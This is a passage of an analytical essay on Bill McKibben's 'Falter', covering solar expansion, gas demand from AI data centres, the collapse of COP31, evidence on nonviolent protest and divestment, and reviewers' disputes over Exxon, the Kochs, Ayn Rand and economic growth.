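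For solar to replace fossil fuel, new clean power has to exceed new electricity demand, and that is getting harder. Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026) reports that the IEA expects demand to grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026, or roughly 1,000 TWh. The IEA expects solar to add about 600 TWh, the same as its count for 2025. That would cover less than 60 per cent of the growth, down from about 70 per cent in 2025. If solar keeps adding the same amount each year while demand grows faster, other clean sources will have to fill a widening gap or fossil generation will rise again.

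Solar panels produce most of their electricity around midday, but batteries can store it for later use. Battery costs fell by 20 per cent in 2024 and another 45 per cent in 2025, a total drop of 56 per cent. Ember calculates that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14 per cent of that year's new solar output to other hours. It expects this share to rise to 34 per cent for 2026, according to Sánchez Molina (2026), in *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*.

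### Gas for data centres and the collapse of COP31

Some of the new demand comes from AI. Data centres accounted for half the growth in American electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA. In September 2026 McKibben quoted a Bloomberg forecast that the gas burned to power data centres will increase by 15 billion cubic feet a day in the decade to 2035. Only four countries burn that much gas today, and the increase is more than double what Bloomberg's research arm predicted the previous December. McKibben calls a data centre "a device for burning natural gas" and thinks the scale of the climate disaster "can hardly be overstated".

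Burning 15 billion cubic feet of gas a day releases about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, not counting leaks. This is roughly what Britain emits, so McKibben is right to compare it to adding a country. But it is less than 1 per cent of the world's fossil emissions and about a fifth of what the IEA thinks recent solar panels prevent. The extra gas would be a serious setback in a decade when emissions need to fall quickly, but it would undo only a little of what solar has achieved.

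Diplomacy has gone worse. COP31, the UN's annual climate conference, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without a cover decision, the main statement of what governments have agreed. According to Al-Monitor's *Dismay as chaotic UN climate talks collapse without a deal* (2026), the talks collapsed over fossil fuels, and the Australian minister who chaired the negotiations blamed "unbridgeable red lines". Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, side with developing countries and write that the European Union threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the need to move away from fossil fuels, which was more than many of those countries would accept. Governments did adopt narrower decisions on finance, adaptation and technology.

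In *Switch to the Sun*, a newsletter post from the next day, McKibben (2026) compares the collapse with the failed Copenhagen talks of 2009. He concluded then that no movement at home would punish leaders for returning without an agreement. Campaigners built such a movement over the following years, and he thinks this is the main reason the Paris talks succeeded in 2015. The movement probably helped, but so did a deal between the United States and China the year before, and a decision to let each country set its own target. His explanation also fits COP31 poorly. European governments, which face some of the strongest climate movements, demanded stronger language, while the resistance came from countries where marches in London or Berlin have little influence.

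McKibben was less worried by the talks than by an IEA forecast that the world will keep installing solar panels at about the 2025 pace until 2040. The agency has wrongly predicted such a plateau many times, but the solar analyst Jenny Chase thinks that this time it "may well be right", because China, which has made about half of recent installations, is slowing down and no other market looks ready to replace it. At that pace, McKibben estimates, the world would run mostly on sun, wind and batteries in forty years, by which time the planet would be "broken". He adds that factories could already make over 1.5 terawatts of panels a year. The world installed about 0.6 terawatts in 2025, so panel supply is not what limits solar.

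Price alone may not be enough to speed up the shift to renewables. Public Seminar argues that money, not fear of disaster, drives most investment in renewables, and that countries also have to close coal plants and stop pipelines, which they are not doing quickly enough. Cheap solar makes coal plants easier to close, but McKibben relies on protest to get them closed.

### From rallies to divestment

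350.org was a small group when its first large effort, in October 2009, produced rallies in 181 countries, but the Copenhagen climate talks failed two months later. By 2019 it had organised more than 20,000 rallies, according to Sierra. It also campaigned against the Keystone XL and Dakota Access oil pipelines and had a budget of $20 million a year, according to *How Bill McKibben Lost the Plot* in The New Atlantis. The developer of Keystone XL gave up in 2021 after President Biden cancelled its permit, but oil has flowed through Dakota Access since 2017. In November 2025 Politico reported that 350.org was suspending its work in the United States and some other countries because its income had fallen.

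Divestment asks universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. McKibben told Sierra that funds worth $8 trillion had divested and that leading companies were finding it hard to raise money for expansion. But the $8 trillion is the total size of the funds, and fossil fuel shares are usually a small part of a fund. Other investors can also buy whatever the funds sell. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance scholars Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical divestment changes a company's cost of capital too little to affect what it builds. Shell, however, has warned its shareholders that divestment campaigns could hurt its share price and access to capital. Campaigners also hope to reduce the industry's political influence by damaging its reputation, which an estimate of capital costs does not measure.

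McKibben's best argument is that delay itself is valuable. While protesters hold up a pipeline or a power station, solar panels keep getting cheaper, and eventually the project stops making financial sense. At the old rate of 21 per cent a year, a two-year delay would make the competing panels 37 per cent cheaper. Prices will not fall at that rate forever, but the argument explains why he treats solar power and protest as working together.

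### Do nonviolent campaigns succeed?

The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

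Their explanation is that far more people are able and willing to join a nonviolent campaign than an armed one. The average nonviolent campaign had about four times as many participants. The police, soldiers and officials whom the government relies on are likely to have relatives and neighbours in a large and varied crowd, and may stop obeying orders.

The comparison is observational. People may take up arms where peaceful protest has failed or where the government is most brutal, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for factors such as regime type, but statistical controls can't remove this problem completely. Many of the campaigns they class as nonviolent also included some rioting.

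Success has since become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 per cent. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth also suggests that governments have learned to divide movements, and that organisers rely too much on marches, which are easy to arrange online, and too little on strikes. McKibben was therefore recommending nonviolence when it was working less well than it had for decades, though still better than violence.

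Lessons from campaigns against dictators may apply only partly, if at all, to climate change. A dictator can fall in a day, which ends the campaign, but cutting emissions takes decades of decisions by many governments, and new governments can reverse them. Climate protesters also use the fossil fuels they oppose. Some activists have relied on Chenoweth's finding that hardly any campaign failed once 3.5 per cent of the population had joined it, but Chenoweth has warned that the figure describes attempts to bring down governments and may not hold for changes in policy. The climate movement is also far below that threshold, since organisers counted 7.6 million people in the worldwide strikes of September 2019, about 0.1 per cent of humanity.

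Research on protests against particular projects is more relevant. In *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020), Leah Temper and colleagues mapped 649 cases of resistance to energy projects and found that more than a quarter of the projects had been cancelled, suspended or delayed. Some would have failed anyway for financial reasons. Still, the result supports a modest version of McKibben's view, that protest can often stop or delay a particular project. But renewable and other low-carbon projects provoked as much conflict as fossil fuel ones, which is less encouraging for him.

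### Protest against AI and gene editing

*Falter* is much vaguer about how to stop AI and germline engineering, the two technologies in its third part. Solar panels don't help with either. McKibben told *Scientific American* only that these technologies would need a movement too, and that it would be "interesting to see" whether people on the left and right who are uneasy about them could work together.

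By 2026 he thought such a movement had appeared, as local opposition to data centres. Third Act, a group he founded for activists over 60, takes part. When AI leaders expressed support for a slowdown that September, he wrote that this resistance and the courage of a few young people inside the industry had created the opening. Opponents usually complain about water, noise, land and electricity bills, but McKibben thinks they also wanted a chance to stand up to the billionaires behind AI.

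Local resistance has stopped some data centers. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opposition had helped to block and $46 billion that it had helped to delay in the two years to March 2025. In the following three months, blocked and delayed projects totalled $98 billion. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. The opposition has also crossed party lines, as McKibben hoped. Republicans made up 55 per cent of the elected officials whom Data Center Watch found opposing projects.

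These are large numbers, but much of the money is in projects that were only delayed, and a company refused in one county can try another. McKibben says the fight against Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis helped to start the movement, but it did not stop the centre from operating, and in 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 of its gas turbines. The politics may be changing faster than the pace of construction. In September 2026 Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania and long a supporter of AI, proposed limits on data centres, and the state's gas producers complained at once.

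It is much less clear whether any of this influenced the AI companies. McKibben attributes their change of tone most immediately to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the warnings that followed. Local opposition may have made politicians more willing to listen, but nobody has shown that it changed the minds of the people building AI, and those who support a slowdown have not necessarily slowed down. Data centres do at least give protesters a target, because they are huge, need permits and have neighbours, so the tactics that worked against pipelines can work against them.

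Germline engineering has no such target, because it needs only a laboratory and a fertility clinic. The existing barriers are laws and professional rules that scientists, regulators and legislators introduced without a mass movement. McKibben has a remedy for fossil fuels and perhaps the beginnings of one for AI, but for the engineering of children he offers little beyond the hope that enough people will object.

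## What the critics answered, and the dispute over causes

Most reviewers admired *Falter*. The Washington Post's reviewer wrote, in a line Macmillan quotes, that McKibben had "made the case as urgently and clearly as can be". Publishers Weekly (2019) gave the book a starred review. Weisman liked how calmly McKibben described the possible end of civilisation, and thought the same calm made his remedies seem worth trying. Kirkus Reviews (2019) found the book compelling but wanted "stronger sources".

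Jared Diamond, a geographer who has also written a book about how societies collapse, reviewed *Falter* for the New York Times. He counted about 18 chapters on grounds for fear and only five on grounds for hope, and said that in his experience most people need "a strong dose of hope" before they will act (quoted in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, 2019). In the longer extract on Book Marks, he adds that McKibben left out some good reasons for hope and that the book might not convince many readers who were hostile to begin with.

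Later research partly supports Diamond. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of climate message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages did best at getting people to share climate information on social media. But none persuaded people to put more work into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, so hopeful messages may not be enough either.

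The Los Angeles Review of Books published one reviewer who called *Falter* a "lyrical masterpiece" and another, the novelist and essayist Roy Scranton (2019), who thought it naive. Scranton had once gone door to door for environmental campaigns with a script known as "the rap", in which the canvasser describes a problem and a solution, names an opponent and asks for help. In his review, *No Happy Ending*, he argues that McKibben tells the same kind of story, in which things will get better if people are good. McKibben writes that "we" can decide not to do something we are capable of doing, and Scranton complains that McKibben never asks who "we" are or how power works. That is a fair criticism of the end of the book, but the middle is almost entirely about who had power and how they used it.

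### Exxon, the Kochs and Ayn Rand

McKibben argues that nobody stopped either danger in time because a small number of powerful people got in the way. He starts with Exxon. In 1977 one of the company's scientists told its executives that their products were causing a greenhouse effect, and that they had five to ten years before hard decisions about energy might become critical. By 1982 Exxon's scientists had concluded that heading off the warming would "require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". Weisman recounts from the book that Exxon used these forecasts to plan its drilling, raising its platforms to allow for higher seas and lengthening its Arctic season. But one Exxon official wanted the company to publicly "emphasize the uncertainty" of the science.

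In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. McKibben likes to imagine Exxon's chief executive going on the news that evening and saying that his own scientists were finding the same thing. In a 2019 talk, The Seattle Public Library's *Bill McKibben discusses Falter*, he said that in that case nobody would have dismissed Exxon as alarmist and the country would have got to work. Instead the industry hired veterans of the tobacco companies' campaigns, and Americans spent 30 years in an "utterly phony debate" about whether the warming was real.

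The evidence about what Exxon knew is very good. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the forecasts that the company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate.

The Koch brothers, Charles and David, ran Koch Industries, a private company with large oil interests, and were among the biggest political donors in America. In *What Is the Climate Movement's State of Play?* (Resilience, 2019), McKibben credits them and the wider industry with pulling the United States out of the Paris Agreement and weakening its fuel-efficiency standards for cars. They certainly had influence. Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group they funded, asked politicians to sign a pledge against any climate law that raised government revenue, and by 2013 more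 than 400 office-holders had signed.

McKibben links the oil industry to Silicon Valley through Ayn Rand, whose heroes are brilliant individuals held back by governments and lesser people. He told Sierra that the people who call *Atlas Shrugged* or *The Fountainhead* their favourite book are "a literal who's who" of cabinet officials and leading industrialists. His examples in *Falter* include Paul Ryan, the former Speaker of the House, and Steve Jobs of Apple. McKibben thinks the Kochs and the technology billionaires share libertarianism, the belief that governments should leave individuals and markets alone, and that both groups feel entitled to change the world without asking anyone else.

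McKibben uses the idea of leverage to explain how so few people could do so much damage. In a passage from page 127 that Foster quotes, he writes that the Kochs and their allies could slow things down "precisely at the moment when we needed to speed up". He told the Los Angeles Times (2019) more bluntly that they were bad people who did bad things at exactly the wrong time and place. He told Sierra that Rand's ideas had leverage too, because they took hold in the most important country at the most important time.

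Some simple arithmetic shows why timing matters so much. If the world emits E this year and then cuts its emissions by a fixed fraction r every year, its total future emissions come to E/r. Suppose it can afford to emit only 50 times this year's amount:

E/r = 50E, so r = 1/50 = 2 per cent a year

If it first waits 30 years with emissions unchanged, it has only 20 years' worth left, and r rises to 1/20, a very steep decline of 5 per cent a year. The real delay was worse, because emissions kept rising. McKibben points out that people have released more carbon dioxide since 1990 than in all of history before that.

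Russell Arben Fox, a political scientist who teaches in Wichita, where Koch Industries has its headquarters, is less impressed by this part of the book. Writing in Front Porch Republic, he accepts McKibben's choice of targets but finds it simplistic to assume that rich donors automatically control elections. He also objects to McKibben's reliance on the historian Nancy MacLean. In *Democracy in Chains* (2017), MacLean traced a libertarian plan to restrict democracy back to the economist James Buchanan. Her critics, some of them on the left, accused her of misreading her sources and quoting them out of context. McKibben would have done better without her, but the case against Exxon rests on the company's own documents rather than her work.

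### A few powerful people or billions of customers

Reviewers disagreed sharply about Rand. The Irish Times' *‘We are deeper in the hole’* called her arguably the most important political philosopher of our time. Foster thinks her philosophy is a string of elementary blunders and that McKibben has mistaken a symptom for a cause. He says somebody needs to explain why clever people took such poor ideas seriously, and he doubts that a healthy culture would have done so.

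Foster finds a better explanation in McKibben's own figures. The average person touches a phone 2,617 times a day and spends about ten hours looking at screens but only 17 minutes exercising. Foster thinks this is plainly addiction, and that Silicon Valley would have no business without it. He extends the idea to shopping in general, arguing that Exxon's oil would be worthless if people did not crave the things it makes possible. He traces both cravings to a "hole in the soul", which opened over centuries as religion lost its credibility, work became mechanical and people moved away from nature. He admits this is only a sketch.

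Addiction describes phones better than it describes petrol. Most drivers want to get somewhere and don't much care what moves the car. In Norway, where taxes favour electric cars, almost nine in ten new cars sold in 2024 were fully electric. Foster could reply that Norwegians want just as many cars, but their emissions will still fall. There is also little sign of a craving for designer babies. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 per cent of Americans approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 19 per cent approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent. Scientists and investors seem to be ahead of their customers, as McKibben would expect.

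Nate Hagens, who left Wall Street to study ecological economics, told McKibben in 2023 on the podcast The Great Simplification that oil companies merely supply a drug to eight billion addicts. He argued that little would change if altruists ran the companies. McKibben replied that Hagens underestimated the disinformation, which he said had wasted time, "the most important single variable".

Comparing Europe with America helps to test this. Europeans and Americans want much the same things, but organised climate denial was always stronger in America. By 2023 the European Union had cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 37 per cent below their 1990 level, while American emissions in 2022 were only about 3 per cent below their 1990 level. Some of the gap has other causes, such as the closure of old factories in eastern Europe after communism and the faster growth of the American population.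 But politics surely accounts for a good part of it, which is evidence against the view that demand decides everything.

The American politics of the 1990s are harder to interpret. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that required nothing of developing countries. The fossil fuel lobby spent about $13 million that year on advertisements against such a treaty. But the unanimous vote suggests that senators from both parties also feared how constituents would react to higher prices and lost jobs. If Exxon had been honest, the debate would have changed, but probably less than McKibben imagines.

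Rand's influence is the weakest part of McKibben's explanation, especially outside America. According to Hagens, private companies control only 13 per cent of the world's fossil fuels, and the governments of countries such as China and Saudi Arabia control the rest. China emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, and He Jiankui edited human embryos there, but no one attributes either to Rand's influence. Belief in free markets also didn't always lead to climate denial. Foster considers Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society pure Rand, yet in 1989 Thatcher asked the United Nations to negotiate a climate convention.

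McKibben could reply that the United States was the largest emitter in the 1990s and that its refusal to act gave other countries an excuse. In a passage on Goodreads' *Falter Quotes*, he also says that what he calls the "government-hating network" worked to stop climate action abroad. That may well be true, but it is an argument about American power and oil money, and it doesn't depend on Rand's writing.

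McKibben writes persuasively that people need nature, community and a sense of limits, but Fox also notices that he never combines these into an account of what a human being is. Without one, McKibben has trouble saying which of people's wants are healthy and which are closer to addiction, and this makes the dispute about demand hard to settle. Foster does have an account, but his talk of a "deep living energy" will not help many readers decide whether a phone is useful or harmful.

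### Does McKibben trace too much to carbon?

Alex Trembath reviewed *Falter* with two other climate books in the Winter 2020 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*. He is deputy director of the Breakthrough Institute, the best-known centre of ecomodernism, the view that technology, cities and economic growth are the best means of protecting the environment. He accepts that climate change makes many problems worse, but he objects to treating it as the one problem beneath all the others, because that hides remedies that could work sooner. A city can build dikes and restore wetlands against the rising sea, and farmers can get better yields, long before the world finishes cutting its emissions.

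Trembath's main example from *Falter* is Syria. McKibben calls it "a commonplace" that record drought helped destabilise the country. He went further in his Seattle Public Library talk, saying that the drought had driven a million farmers into the cities and helped to spark the civil war, which drove a million refugees towards Europe and upset politics there. Trembath answers that national security experts are divided on the question.

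Scientists also disagree about whether drought contributed to the Syrian war. Colin Kelley and colleagues (2015), in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought*, found that human influence had made a drought that severe two to three times as likely, and argued that it contributed to the unrest. Jan Selby and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*. They concluded that the drought had driven far fewer people from their farms than the usual figures implied, and found no good evidence that these migrants had helped to start the uprising. The government had also cut fuel and fertiliser subsidies, which hurt the same farmers, and its forces shot at peaceful protesters. McKibben's word "helped" is defensible, but "commonplace" is not, because researchers dispute the link.

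McKibben has a better argument for treating climate change as a special case. On The Great Simplification he compared it with America's long failure to introduce national health care. People die because of that delay, but it doesn't make the reform much harder to carry out later. With the climate, "the ratchet only works one way", and nobody has a plan for refreezing the Arctic. This is a reason to deal with carbon early, even when other problems would be easier to solve, though it doesn't show that carbon causes those problems.

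### Growth as cause or cure

Trembath thinks people will manage climate change better on "a richer, more interconnected, more technological planet". Cyclone Fani, which McKibben mentioned in his Seattle talk, is a good example, though he did not intend it as one. The storm was approaching eastern India that night, and he told the audience that the government was trying to evacuate 11 million people. Odisha state moved about 1.2 million people to safety, and the storm killed 64 people there. A somewhat stronger cyclone had killed nearly 10,000 people in the state in 1999. Over the next 20 years, India's income per person more than doubled, and Odisha built shelters and warning systems. Wealth helps less with some other dangers. Odisha could not move people's houses and crops out of the storm's path, and shelters do not make it possible for farm labourers to work through dangerous heat.

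Daly takes almost the opposite view. He expects that any serious effort to solve the climate, water or biodiversity crisis will lead people to the cause of all three, the continuous physical growth of the economy, which displaces and degrades the rest of the world. He proposes a steady-state economy, one whose use of materials and energy stays constant at a level the planet can sustain. He thinks switching to renewable energy isn't enough, because a renewable resource stops being renewable once people use it faster than it recovers.

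That last point is true of forests and fish but not of sunlight, which nobody can use up. Land and metals limit solar power instead. When Hagens raised the problem of metals, McKibben answered that the lithium in a battery keeps working for about 25 years, whereas people burn coal once and have to mine more the next day. Daly's broader claim has better support. According to the UN Environment Programme, people now extract more than 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, over three times as much as in 1970, while the population has only a little more than doubled. Growth explains McKibben's other danger less well, though. Daly blames technology billionaires' hope of living forever on a loss of shared moral purpose, not on the size of the economy.

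For climate change, some rough numbers show how much growth matters. Emissions equal the size of the economy multiplied by emissions per unit of output. A 45 per cent cut in ten years, which is about what UNEP's best case requires, means that emissions have to fall by 5.8 per cent a year. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, emissions per unit of output have to fall faster than that:

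1 − 0.942/1.03 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 per cent a year

Emissions per unit of economic output have fallen by only about 2.1 per cent a year recently, so the ecomodernists need them to fall four times as fast. Ending growth would help by lowering the required rate to 5.8 per cent. But if growth stopped and nothing else changed, emissions would be only about 19 per cent lower after ten years, and most of the cuts needed would still have to come from technology. This estimate is favourable to Daly, since an economy that isn't growing might also replace its old power stations more slowly.

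The record of rich countries gives both sides some support. The European Union's economy grew by 68 per cent between 1990 and 2023 while its emissions fell, so the two are compatible. An essay that Resilience published in August 2019, in reply to McKibben, argues that growth is not compatible with cuts fast enough to stay below 2°C, and that deep cuts have happened only during recessions or upheavals. *Is green growth happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023) examined 11 rich countries with growing economies and falling emissions, and found that at the pace they had managed, cutting emissions by 95 per cent would take more than 220 years on average. The pace could quicken, though, now that solar panels and batteries are so much cheaper.

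McKibben sympathizes with Daly. In Scientific American's *Breaking the Growth Habit* (2010), he said that the planet could no longer support the growth of the past 200 years, and in *Falter* he writes that there is a time for growth and a time for maturity. Trembath calls this "eco-primitivism", which is unfair because McKibben wants solar panels built all over the world. But McKibben doesn't make ending growth a condition of action. In the Resilience essay, he wrote that he didn't know how to change "the system", and that climate change was too urgent to wait until he found out.

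McKibben told Hagens that most people are "not deeply invested in the idea of increasing GDP" and care more about fairness. His evidence was that growth under President Biden had not cheered anybody up. The argument is weak because people who never think about GDP still notice when they lose their jobs, and voters tend to punish governments for recessions.

The ecomodernist criticism continued after *Falter*. Ted Nordhaus, who co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, reviewed McKibben's *Here Comes the Sun* in the Fall 2025 issue of The New Atlantis. He wrote that McKibben had become an unreliable narrator who reports on campaigns he helps to run. According to Nordhaus, McKibben wrote in the New Yorker in 2023 to promote a study critical of gas exports, without telling readers that its author had released it early at McKibben's request.

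Nordhaus also disputes the explanation that McKibben has given since *Falter*. He asks why solar power needs subsidies and marches if it is the cheapest energy on Earth. Even if oil companies did spread doubt, he argues, that can't explain why utilities and households would refuse to buy something cheaper. He concludes that solar isn't as cheap as McKibben claims, because panels average only about a quarter of their maximum output and somebody has to pay for storage or backup. McKibben cites the investment bank Lazard's estimate that solar costs half as much as coal or gas, but Nordhaus points out that this advantage disappears in the same report once it includes those extra costs.

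This was a good point about 2024, but batteries have become much cheaper since. It also doesn't rule out the political explanation. Nordhaus himself writes that the Trump administration and Congress have turned taxes and permit rules against renewables, "likely to far greater effect" than environmentalists achieved against fossil fuels. If politicians can hold back solar power now that it is cheap, the oil industry's allies could have held it back in the 1990s, when it was expensive and needed government help to become cheap.
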